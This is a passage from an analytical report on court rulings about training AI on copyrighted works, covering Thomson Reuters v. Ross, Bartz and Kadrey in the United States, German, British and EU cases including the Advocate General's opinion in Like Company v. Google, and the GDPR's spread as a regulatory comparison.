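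On the first factor, the panel compared the two products' purposes. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool that did the same. Training was only an intermediate step, which made the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the court dealt with the precedents Ross cited. Google had scanned whole libraries to build a book search tool, which had a different purpose from the books and could lead readers to buy them. The software cases allowed copying that was necessary. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions, but it used the headnotes because they were quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

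The panel reached the same result as Bibas but did not adopt all his reasoning. He had counted the third factor in Ross's favour because the finished product never displayed the headnotes. The panel counted it against Ross, which had taken more than it needed, and noted that every headnote is a complete work. The panel was also more cautious about whether headnotes are original enough for copyright. Bibas had thought that even a headnote copied word for word from an opinion could qualify, because an editor had chosen the passage. The panel left that open because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a verbatim copy.

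Ross had little defence on market harm. It had advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. The court also found a "rapidly developing" market in licences to train AI on headnotes (Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*), even though Thomson Reuters had sold no such licences to others. This finding could matter more to other AI companies than the rest of the opinion, because few of them compete as directly with the owners of their training data.

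### Rival readings of the *Ross* decision

The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Most of the large suits over generative AI are in California and New York, where courts may consider the ruling but do not have to follow it.

Judges there could easily distinguish the Ross ruling. Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed three differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: Ross's system was not generative, headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. Ross's conduct was also unusual. According to Brinsa, Ross had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the rules, and the court said that this counted against Ross to whatever extent good faith matters.

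Rights holders nevertheless read the opinion broadly, as in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. The best argument for this reading is that the court considered the purpose of the finished product, not just the training step. A judge can apply that method to a chatbot that answers questions people once took to a newspaper or a reference book. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of which don't compete with any particular work in its training data, so the same method could also favour the developer.

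Critics think the court made mistakes that other courts may repeat. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance objects to the court's treatment of merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect an expression when there are very few ways to express the idea. There may be very few ways to state a legal rule briefly and accurately. The group had warned earlier that Bibas's reasoning could threaten artists who sketch famous paintings and scholars who copy material to analyse it, according to IPWatchdog's *Amici Back AI Company's Third Circuit Appeal of Summary Judgment* (2025).

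Both camps question the distinction between generative and other AI. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag complained in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) that Bibas had drawn it without explaining why it mattered. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025), which describes a brief in support of Ross, noted that many of the fundamental questions are the same for both kinds of AI. If they are right, the distinction may not keep courts from applying the ruling's reasoning to generative AI for long.

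AI developers can cite the Third Circuit's own case law in reply. In April 2026 the court decided that UpCodes, a free website for building codes, was likely to succeed with a fair use defence. UpCodes had republished private technical standards that governments had made part of the law. It copied them word for word, but for a distinct purpose, to tell people what the law is. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* points out that the owner of the standards also failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market.

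Secondhand accounts can overstate what a court decided, and a legal brief that relied on them would spread the error. In this decision, the court weighed the licensing market with three other factors, in a case about a direct competitor, but Mills presents it as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The article also says that the Third Circuit affirmed a finding in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a California case that never came before that court.

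Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that copyright lawyers expected the Third Circuit's reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately. In early December 2026 the opinion was barely two months old, too recent for other courts' treatment of it to reveal much.

### Two answers in San Francisco

Two federal judges in San Francisco issued the first substantial rulings on generative AI two days apart in June 2025, while Ross's appeal was pending. Both rulings concerned books and favoured the developer on training, but the judges disagreed about why.

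In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's AI model, Claude, on books was highly transformative and a fair use. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Alsup held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, but keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) praised the ruling as nuanced.

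In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria also found the training highly transformative. He ruled for Meta but stressed that these authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence, and that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general. He treated Meta's downloading of pirated books as part of the training, whereas Alsup had judged such downloading separately.

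Alsup and Chhabria disagreed most sharply about market harm. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* feared that AI would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that schools teach children to write well, and said that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model lets one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. He called this harm market dilution and expected it to defeat fair use in many future cases. For example, a model trained on romance novels might never repeat a sentence from any of them but still produce enough cheap romances to reduce their sales.

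Chhabria's remarks on dilution were dicta, since Meta won. But future plaintiffs can learn from them what evidence to collect, so the remarks may influence later cases more than the result does. The US Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory in a report the month before. Critics of the theory argue that copyright protects an author's expression and has never protected a share of the market for a genre.

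| Factor | *Ross*, trial court, 2025 | *Ross*, Third Circuit, 2026 | *Bartz*, on training | *Kadrey* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Owner | Owner | Developer | Developer |
| Nature of the work | Developer | Developer, slightly | Owner | Owner |
| Amount copied | Developer | Owner | Developer | Developer |
| Market harm | Owner | Owner | Developer | Developer, for lack of evidence |
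| Fair use? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In all four rulings, the side that won the first factor also won the fourth and the case. This is partly because a product with the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it. A court could therefore reconcile *Ross* and *Bartz* by holding that training is fair unless the product serves the same purpose as the works it was trained on.

The two San Francisco judges also show that a cascade is not inevitable. Chhabria had read Alsup's opinion and openly criticised it, so later courts have two independent analyses to compare. But neither opinion binds other judges, and according to Mills, the cases that would test generative AI directly were still under way in late October 2026.

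### The *Bartz* settlement

Anthropic had won on training but still faced a trial over the pirated library. American law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. The case covered about 482,000 books, so the possible damages ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. Mills dates the final court approval to July 2026.

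The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review Alsup's ruling. If the case had continued, the first appellate decision might have been about a generative model.

The payment was for piracy, and the agreement gave Anthropic no licence for future training. The $3,100 figure is therefore poor evidence of what a licence to train on a book is worth. However, Mills reports that court filings already cite it as a benchmark for damages.

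The settlement may also have encouraged plaintiffs to focus on how companies obtain their data. On 19 October 2026, Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic, claiming, among other things, that it got around technical barriers on their websites. Such a claim might succeed even if the training itself was fair use.

### How licences can harden an early answer

Private deals can strengthen a legal rule that no higher court has confirmed. The law professor James Gibson described the process in *Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (2007). Fair use is uncertain and the penalties for guessing wrong are severe, so cautious companies buy licences they may not need. Courts then see that companies pay for this kind of use and count the loss of such payments as market harm. This makes copying without a licence harder to defend, so more companies pay. Copyright can thus expand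 without legislation.

Suppose a developer believes that a court would be 80% likely to find its training fair, and that losing would cost $3,100 a book. Its expected loss is 20% of $3,100, or $620 a book, so it would rather buy a licence at any price below that. Several developers buy licences. A court then counts lost licence fees as harm, and the next developer puts its chance of winning at only 60%. Its expected loss is $1,240 a book, so it will pay up to twice as much for a licence, even though neither the statute nor the effect of training on book sales has changed. A developer that feared bankruptcy would pay even more than its expected loss.

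The law on photocopying developed in a similar way. In 1973 a federal court held that government medical libraries could copy journal articles for researchers without paying. Publishers later helped to set up a clearing house that sold photocopying licences. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), another court ruled against an oil company whose scientist had copied articles for his files, partly because the company could by then have bought a licence. The new market was not the only possible reason for the different result, since the first defendant was a public body and the second a business.

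AI companies have been licensing training data since 2023, before any court had ruled on whether they needed to. News Corp and OpenAI made a deal in 2024 that press reports valued at more than $250 million over five years. Later that year the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence. The law firm Stevens & Lee predicted in *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* that a ruling against Ross would probably speed up the trend.

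Gibson's account may fit the AI industry less well than it fits publishing or film, because the largest developers can afford to litigate, and several have. But a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on content may not mind a licensing requirement that keeps smaller rivals out.

### The circularity objection

Critics say that courts reason in a circle when they count lost licence fees as harm. An owner is entitled to a fee for training only if training without permission is unlawful, which is what the court must decide. Counting these fees would also defeat every fair use defence, because an owner can always say that the defendant should have paid.

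Courts have responded by limiting which markets count. In *Texaco*, the court counted only those that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Under this approach, a court first asks, as a question of fact, whether owners and users would trade in such rights if the law required a license. The answer is usually no for a parody, since few authors would license an attack on their own work, but it is increasingly yes for training data. The statute also refers to the "potential market", which suggests that Congress wanted courts to look beyond existing sales.

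This reply makes the test less absolute, but the reasoning is still partly circular, since a market may be likely to develop only because companies fear that courts will require licences. In March 2025 another California judge, Eumi Lee, refused to order Anthropic to stop using song lyrics for training while a suit by music publishers continued. The publishers said they were losing licence fees, but she was unwilling to define a licensing market before anyone had settled whether training was fair use.

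A 2006 case about concert posters in a book on the Grateful Dead sets a stronger limit. The publisher had tried to license the posters and then used them anyway. The court held that lost fees do not count as harm when the use is transformative. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. Bibas and the Third Circuit did count the training-data market, but they had found little or nothing transformative in Ross's use. The feedback that Gibson describes therefore depends on the first factor, which considers whether the use is transformative. If courts keep treating generative training as transformative, thousands of licences may have little effect on the law. If they extend the *Ross* reasoning to generative models, the licences already signed will be available as evidence.

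Courts could also examine what a developer paid for in a licence. A developer may want clean files, paywalled articles or daily updates, and would pay for those even if training needed no permission. The Copyright Office's 2025 report gave weight to licensing only where a licensing market is available or feasible. A judge could go further and ask how much of the price was for convenience and how much for protection from lawsuits. Most of these contracts are confidential, so the parties would have to disclose them.

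### Evidence of lock-in

The *Ross* rule has not clearly met the first part of the test for lock-in, which is adoption by later bodies or by companies. The Third Circuit's affirmance was an appeal in the same case, so it does not count as adoption by a later body. The growth of licensing is not clear evidence of adoption by companies, because it began before Bibas ruled against Ross and is at least partly a response to the lawsuits themselves.

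Much of the agreement between Bibas and the Third Circuit stems from *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court said that the first fair use factor is unlikely to favor a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original. Under that standard, Ross would probably have lost in most courts, regardless of the order in which the cases were decided. The order matters more for how courts treat the licensing market. If an appeals court had first ruled in *Bartz* that lost training fees never count, the Third Circuit might have relied on direct competition alone.

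The Supreme Court or Congress could still replace the rule with fairly little disruption. Many licences last only a few years, so developers could let them expire if courts decided that training needed no licence. Publishers would lose that income, however, and would have more reason to lobby against the change the longer they had depended on it. A late ruling that generative training does need a licence could cost developers more. They cannot easily remove one author's books from a finished model, so they would have to pay for past copying or train again.

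## Training on copyrighted works in courts outside the United States

EU law has no general defence like fair use, so copying a protected work without permission is lawful only if it meets the conditions of a specific exception. The most important exception for AI covers text and data mining, which a 2019 EU directive defines as automated analysis of digital text and data that generates information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

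Research organisations may copy works to mine them for scientific research, and the owners cannot object. Anyone else, including a company, may copy works for mining unless the owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Both groups need lawful access to the works.

The EU adopted the directive more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so courts have to decide whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. The European Copyright Society (2025), an independent group of academics, thought the directive's mining exception could cover some training operations, "but certainly not all aspects" of developing and using a model.

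### How one court answers for 27 countries

Each member state has written the exception into its own law, and national courts apply it first. If a national court is unsure what the EU rule means, it can pause the case and refer a question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A court whose decision nobody can appeal generally has to refer the question unless the answer is already clear. The Court of Justice interprets the rule, and the national court then decides the case. Before the Court of Justice rules on a new point of law, one of its Advocates General publishes a reasoned proposal, which the judges can reject.

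The answer of the Court of Justice of the European Union also binds other national courts that face a similar problem, according to its press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). A first ruling in Luxembourg therefore binds courts in 27 countries, while the *Ross* ruling binds trial courts in three American states and one territory. British courts have not had to follow new decisions from Luxembourg since the end of 2020.

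### A photograph in a training dataset

A Hamburg court issued the first European ruling in September 2024. LAION, a German non-profit, had built a free dataset of almost six billion image links with descriptions, which companies used to train image generators. LAION had downloaded the images to check that each matched its description. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because one of the images was his.

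The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the exception for scientific research, but it also discussed the exception open to companies. The website that displayed the disputed photograph had banned automated downloads in its terms of use, in ordinary English. The judges suggested in dicta that a ban written this way might be machine-readable, since AI systems can now understand it.

In December 2025 the appeals court in Hamburg also ruled for LAION but disagreed about the opt-out. It considered what software could do in 2021, when LAION downloaded the image, and found that the sentence was not machine-readable at that time. Under this approach, the same sentence could be an invalid opt-out in 2021 and a valid one today, so this part of the law can change without any court overruling an earlier decision. The case has since gone to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to Conventus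 Law.

Neither Hamburg court had to decide whether a trained model contains copies, because Kneschke's complaint was about the dataset.

### London and Munich disagree about the model

Two courts answered that question a week apart in November 2025. In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main copyright claims during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images.

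Getty kept a claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into Britain. Its reason was that making the model had involved copying Getty's photographs, and it did not claim that the model stored them. On 4 November Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could be an infringing copy. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it had never contained or stored the photographs. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal.

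On 11 November a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, had shown that simple prompts made ChatGPT return the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The judges concluded that the model had memorised the lyrics, and that lyrics stored in a model's parameters are copies even though they are stored only as numerical values. They held that the text and data mining exception did not cover these copies. OpenAI could appeal.

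The Munich and London decisions conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich judges had evidence that the model could reproduce particular works, while Getty had not argued in London that the model contained its photographs. If a claimant proved that a model had memorised a particular picture, a British court could distinguish the London ruling.

In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Wyczik argues that the Munich court stretched the meaning of reproduction and undermined the purpose of the mining exception. *Copyright in Formaldehyde* warns against treating the judgment as a precedent on AI training in general. Training has several stages, and the files a developer collects at the start are plainly copies, whatever the finished model contains.

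### Six melodies and 176 attempts

The same Munich judges extended their reasoning to music on 31 July 2026. GEMA had sued Suno, an American company whose software turns text prompts into songs. GEMA entered the lyrics, title and style of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", but nothing about their melodies. The software returned recognisable versions of the original tunes.

According to Conventus Law, the court reasoned that the tunes must have come from the model. Suno objected that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The judges replied that GEMA had complained about only six works, and that models are more likely to memorise works that occur often in that data. They did not require an exact copy, because audio models discard detail by design.

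GEMA had repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times, which could matter on appeal. If an unrelated song had a 1% chance of closely resembling the original, 176 attempts would produce at least one match about 83% of the time. If the chance were one in a million, the probability would be below 0.02%. The chance of closely matching a whole melody is probably nearer to one in a million, but the court refused to appoint an expert who could have tested this, saying that Suno had not engaged with the research in evidence and had offered no other explanation.

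The court accepted that the mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but held that it does not cover works memorised in the model. The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not allow training on protected works at all. Suno also lacked lawful access because it had bypassed a technical barrier on YouTube to download the recordings.

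The judgment is not final.

| Date | Court | Who won on copyright | Does the model contain copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2024 | Hamburg Regional Court | LAION | Not at issue |
| 4 November 2025 | High Court, London | Stability AI | No |
| 11 November 2025 | Munich Regional Court | GEMA, against OpenAI | Yes, of memorised lyrics |
| 10 December 2025 | Hamburg appeals court | LAION | Not at issue |
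| 31 July 2026 | Munich Regional Court | GEMA, against Suno | Yes, of memorised music |

The London and Munich judges had little opportunity to influence each other in 2025. Smith ruled first, in London, but the Munich judges had already held their hearing in September. In the Suno case, the Munich judges did study foreign rulings closely, because Suno had trained its models in the United States. The court therefore applied American law to the training and had to decide whether it was fair use.

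The German court compared Suno's conduct with the developers' conduct in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two San Francisco rulings in favour of AI developers. It distinguished both cases because the training material had not reappeared in the outputs. A citation search would find both rulings in the judgment, although the court declined to follow their result.

### *Like Company v. Google*

The Munich court could have referred its questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union but saw no need to. A court in Budapest had already referred questions to it in a separate case on 3 April 2025.

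Like Company runs free Hungarian news websites that earn money from advertising. In July 2023, one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. The answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and said that critics feared for the dolphins. None of these details were in the article, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026).

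Like Company relies on a right that the 2019 directive gave press publishers over the online use of their publications by internet companies. This right is separate from copyright, which Like Company does not claim in its articles. The Hungarian court asked four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

The publisher says that Google copied its articles to train the model and Gemini's answers replace visits to its website. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, Google replied that Gemini stores no copies of articles and generates new text from probabilities.

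Commentators soon doubted that the case was suitable for deciding the law on training. *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the mining exception the "billion-euro question" but described its connection with the facts as "spurious at best". A user had asked for a summary of one article, and that request is weak evidence of what Google had used to train the model months earlier.

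### The Advocate General on training

The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) came on 3 November, 19 months after the Hungarian court sent its questions. In it, Maciej Szpunar advised the Court to reject the two training questions as hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on Like Company's articles. He also thought that training is not an "online use" of a press publication.

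He answered the questions all the same, to help the Court if it disagreed with him. In his view, the mining exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works without permission. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, sets out the limits:

- A developer needs lawful access. It may not collect works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or get around technical protection.
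- A developer must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to avoid. Terms of use might also be enough if current programs can reliably understand them.

The first limit would probably exclude Anthropic's downloads of pirated books in *Bartz* from the exception, even though an American judge ruled that the training itself was fair use.

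Szpunar also acknowledged that companies already buy licences for training, but still concluded that the exception applies. In *Ross*, the Third Circuit applied a different legal test, counted a market of this kind against the developer, and reached the opposite result.

In the same hypothetical part of the opinion, he discussed whether a trained model is itself a copy. If the Court accepts his advice and rejects the training questions, its judgment will not settle the disagreement between the London and Munich courts. Verfassungsblog (2025) had predicted that the Court could probably avoid this "tricky question".

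Szpunar warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional and reserved the right to refine them in later cases, but lawyers can still cite them. The Munich court's broadest statement, that unavoidable memorisation would rule out the exception entirely, is hard to reconcile with his general approval of training. A developer appealing against that court's judgments can now quote his detailed argument, although neither the Munich court nor a higher German court would have to follow it.

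### The Advocate General on chatbot answers

Szpunar thinks the Court should focus on the chatbot's answers. When a user asks about the news, Gemini can retrieve current web pages and write an answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He considers this an online use of the articles, so the publishers' right applies. But the right protects only the way an article expresses the news, so anyone may repeat the facts.

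On his approach, a chatbot infringes the publisher's right to control copying in either of two situations:

1. It reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a technical block on automated copying.
2. Its answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point that a reader no longer needs the original.

A paraphrase can infringe if it follows the original closely enough. For example, a chatbot could report that a singer wants to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, but it could not retell a whole article about it in nearly the same words. If the chatbot's answers systematically reuse the publisher's expression this way, the provider also infringes the publisher's right to control whether the public can access the publication.

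The provider is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open to everyone have implicitly agreed to this use.

The opinion was a mixed result for Google, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented it as a defeat. Szpunar thought that Like Company's own example did not appear to infringe, and that Google seemed to have taken appropriate measures. An answer that invents most of its details is unlikely to replace the original article.

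The judges began deliberating after the opinion and had not ruled by early December 2026. Sixteen days after the opinion, Szpunar applied the publishers' right again in another case, about a Belgian law on payments to publishers and artists. In his view, a service needs the publisher's permission to reuse an article the publisher has already put online (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). The two opinions are consistent, but both are Szpunar's, so they count as one independent reading of the law.

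### Murky facts and unsourced premises

The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the Request for Preliminary Ruling* urged the Court to be cautious. It called the Hungarian court's request "factually murky" because the request confused a chatbot with a language model and a search engine. The request also mixed questions about authors' copyright with questions about the separate right of press publishers. The Society feared that a "rash decision" would push Europe towards a licensing economy in which foreign multinationals offer AI as a service, without ensuring that creators consent or get a fair share.

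This matters because the Court of Justice depends heavily on the facts the national court sends. It can ask that court to clarify its request, but it does not normally hear experts on how a product works. Szpunar's advice to leave training aside would reduce the risk but not remove it, since the remaining questions also depend on how chatbots retrieve and use articles.

Claims about the market need evidence too. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the law professor Thibault Schrepel checked all 239 numbered points in Szpunar's opinion for claims about matters such as prices, licences and bargaining. Schrepel counted 34, and Szpunar gave no source for 18 of them. Szpunar also cited none of the five competition authorities that had examined dealings between publishers and Google since 2020.

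Schrepel acknowledges that lacking a source does not make a premise wrong, and that several of these premises are standard. His main objection is to Szpunar's claim that the proposed rules leave publishers in "a strong bargaining position". Szpunar reasons that chatbots need news articles, so publishers who can block them can charge for access. But Szpunar also notes that Google uses the same automated programs for its chatbot and its search engine. A publisher that blocks these programs may also disappear from search results.

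Suppose a news site earns €100,000 a month from advertising, €60,000 of it from readers who arrive through Google's search engine, and loses another €10,000 a month because chatbot answers reduce visits. If blocking Google's programs stopped the answers but also removed the site from search results, the site would recover €10,000 and lose €60,000. Knowing this, Google would have little reason to pay for a licence.

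The example would change if publishers could block chatbots without leaving search. Google would also find it harder to ignore a collective refusal by many publishers than a refusal by one. Szpunar's test for copied wording does not depend on bargaining power, so the Court could adopt it without accepting his account of the market. That account matters more to his claim that the result is fair to both sides.

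### The case for an early answer

A ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg would prevent a split among European courts like those between American circuits. When courts split, companies may follow the strictest one everywhere, and in Europe that could be a regional court in Munich. Publishers also need to know whether a line in their terms of use protects their works from being used for training.

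A drawback of a Court of Justice ruling is that national courts stop reaching independent answers. If each court were as accurate as the worked example of an information cascade assumes, a majority of five independent courts would be right about 84% of the time. The Court of Justice would have to be right at least that often on its own to do as well as waiting for five. It may well be that accurate on the meaning of a directive, since it hears from national governments and the European Commission as well as the parties. It is less likely to be on how language models store text, especially when the national court has described the technology badly.

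The Court could rule now on whether the publishers' right covers retrieved articles, because people need that guidance, and answer the training questions later, in a case with evidence about what a developer copied. The LAION case may be suitable, because Germany's Federal Court of Justice would generally have to refer the question to the Court if it thought the meaning of the exception was unclear.

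### China and India

Chinese courts ruled early on the output of AI systems. In February 2024, a few months after *Li v. Liu*, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, and to prevent the site from generating similar pictures. It did not order anyone to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company had not trained the model.

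Later that year, a court in Hangzhou held another platform liable for helping its users infringe. The users had uploaded Ultraman pictures to train small add-on models, which other users could apply. An appeals court upheld the decision in December 2024. The two cases involved the same character but different kinds of liability, so they provide little evidence that one court copied the other. Neither court decided whether a developer may train a large commercial model on protected works.

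In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. The court set out to decide whether storing ANI's articles for training infringes copyright, whether using them to generate answers does, and whether either use counts as fair dealing, a narrower defence than fair use. It also had to decide whether it had jurisdiction, since OpenAI's servers are abroad. In December 2025, a government committee proposed letting developers train on any lawfully accessed work in exchange for royalties, with no right for copyright owners to opt out. If Parliament adopted that plan, it could supersede any ruling by the court on training.

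### Evidence of lock-in

None of the European rulings clearly meets the first part of the test for lock-in, which is adoption by a later body or by companies. The Munich court followed its own OpenAI ruling in the Suno case, but the same judges decided both. The Hamburg appeals court ruled in the same dispute as the court below it. Cornelißen mentions that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to respect a common robots.txt signal for opting out of AI training, but news of the plan appeared the day before Szpunar's opinion, so the opinion did not cause it.

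Future agreement among EU courts will also be weak evidence that early rulings influenced later ones, because all of these courts apply the same directive and must follow the Court of Justice once it has ruled. The order of cases has still affected which issues the Court considers first. If LAION's case had reached the Court first, the judges would have had a real dispute about mining for AI training. Because the Hungarian reference arrived first, the Court's first judgment on generative AI may not address training at all.

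National rulings are still fairly easy to undo, since higher courts can reverse them, but a judgment from the EU's Court of Justice would be harder to undo. National courts could ask the Court to reconsider, but only the Court itself or the EU's legislature could change the rule. The AI Act of 2024, the EU's main law on AI, already builds on the copyright exception for text and data mining by requiring developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright owners' opt-outs. That duty would lose much of its purpose if the Court later held that the exception never covers training, and developers who had relied on the exception could owe damages for works whose owners had never opted out.

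## How the EU's data protection law spread

A judgment of the EU's Court of Justice binds courts in 27 countries, but an EU law can also influence countries where it has no legal force. The best-documented example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR requires anyone who uses information about identifiable people to have one of six legal grounds, such as consent. People can ask for a copy of their data and often have it deleted. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

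The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, who has tracked data privacy laws for many years, counted 172 countries that had one by March 2025 (Greenleaf, 2025, *172 countries with data privacy laws*). On average, 3.3 countries a year have passed their first such law since 1973, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Totals depend on what counts as a data privacy law and whether laws not yet in effect are included. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey, in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, give a lower figure for about the same time.

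The GDPR followed decades of data protection laws and took four years to pass. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, and the EU adopted a data protection directive in 1995. By 2012, 81 countries had general data protection laws, according to *The European model*, published by CNIL, the French data protection regulator. That is almost half of Greenleaf's 2025 total. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the GDPR in January 2012. Members of the European Parliament tabled almost 4,000 amendments, and the EU adopted the final text in 2016. The GDPR is therefore better evidence of how a large market's rules spread than of what happens to a rushed first ruling.

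### Companies that follow EU rules everywhere

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), the legal scholar Anu Bradford gave this kind of influence its name and argued that the EU can spread its rules without international institutions or other countries' cooperation. Companies may apply EU rules to customers elsewhere (the de facto effect), or governments may copy the rules into their own law (the de jure effect).

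Bradford expects companies to apply EU rules worldwide under five conditions:

- The EU market is too large for them to give up.
- EU institutions have the expertise to write detailed rules and the power to enforce them.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is usually lawful in other countries too.
- The rules protect people who cannot easily move. Investors can take their money out of Europe to avoid a financial rule, but European consumers mostly stay.
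- One version of the product costs less than several.

The last condition explains why a company may follow some EU rules globally and others only in Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) expresses it as a comparison of profits. Suppose a company earns €100 million a year from hiring software outside the EU. A version that meets EU rules is slower to use, so it would earn only €97 million there, and it would cost €2 million more to run. Maintaining a separate version for other countries would cost €8 million. The company would make €95 million outside the EU with one version and €92 million with two, so it sells the EU version everywhere.

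Now suppose the EU requires only a warning label, which would put off 1% of customers elsewhere. Engineers can switch it off by country for €100,000. The company makes €99 million with the label and €99.9 million without it, so it shows the label only in the EU.

The evidence on how companies responded to the GDPR is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study in which 58% of popular websites let American users both delete their data and take a copy elsewhere. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, so the law reached some firms with no European customers. In *Filling the Void*, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found that 75% of the companies in their sample used the same privacy policy on their American and European websites. They think the cost of meeting different standards within one company explains this.

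Frankenreiter (2022) reached a different conclusion after comparing online services' privacy policies. Google and Facebook had introduced policies worldwide that seemed to comply with the GDPR, but he called them "outliers, not the norm" in a ProMarket summary of his study. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because their samples differ and a company can publish one policy for everyone while reserving some rights for Europeans in a separate section.

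Companies' behaviour is better evidence of the GDPR's spread than their policies. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert et al., 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Websites substantially reduced their contacts with outside technology providers, including websites that the GDPR did not cover. This suggests that the law changed behaviour beyond its legal reach, but the Cambridge Analytica scandal could have made websites everywhere more cautious. News that the consultancy had misused Facebook data broke in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect.

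### How governments come to copy EU law

One way the GDPR can spread to other countries is through the foreign companies it covers. It applies to a company outside the EU that offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. A company that already complies may lobby for a similar law at home, because it has less to lose from one and its local rivals would face the same costs. Siegmann and Anderljung say researchers have demonstrated this process for only one EU regulation, a scheme for managing companies' environmental performance. Some large technology companies did call for an American equivalent of the GDPR, but it is unclear how much such lobbying achieves.

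**Adequacy decisions** give governments a more direct reason to copy the law. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU. Companies can usually meet its conditions with special contracts, but these cost money and may not survive a legal challenge. If the Commission decides that a country protects data adequately, companies can send data there without these safeguards.

The Commission has applied this standard flexibly. Schwartz (2019) found that the EU negotiated with individual countries and accepted different ways of meeting the standard. Japan, for example, gained an adequacy decision in 2019 after adopting supplementary rules that protect only data from Europe. *EU adequacy assessments* finds that the criteria have become stricter over time, but that the Commission has also taken trade into account and approved countries that fell short of EU standards.

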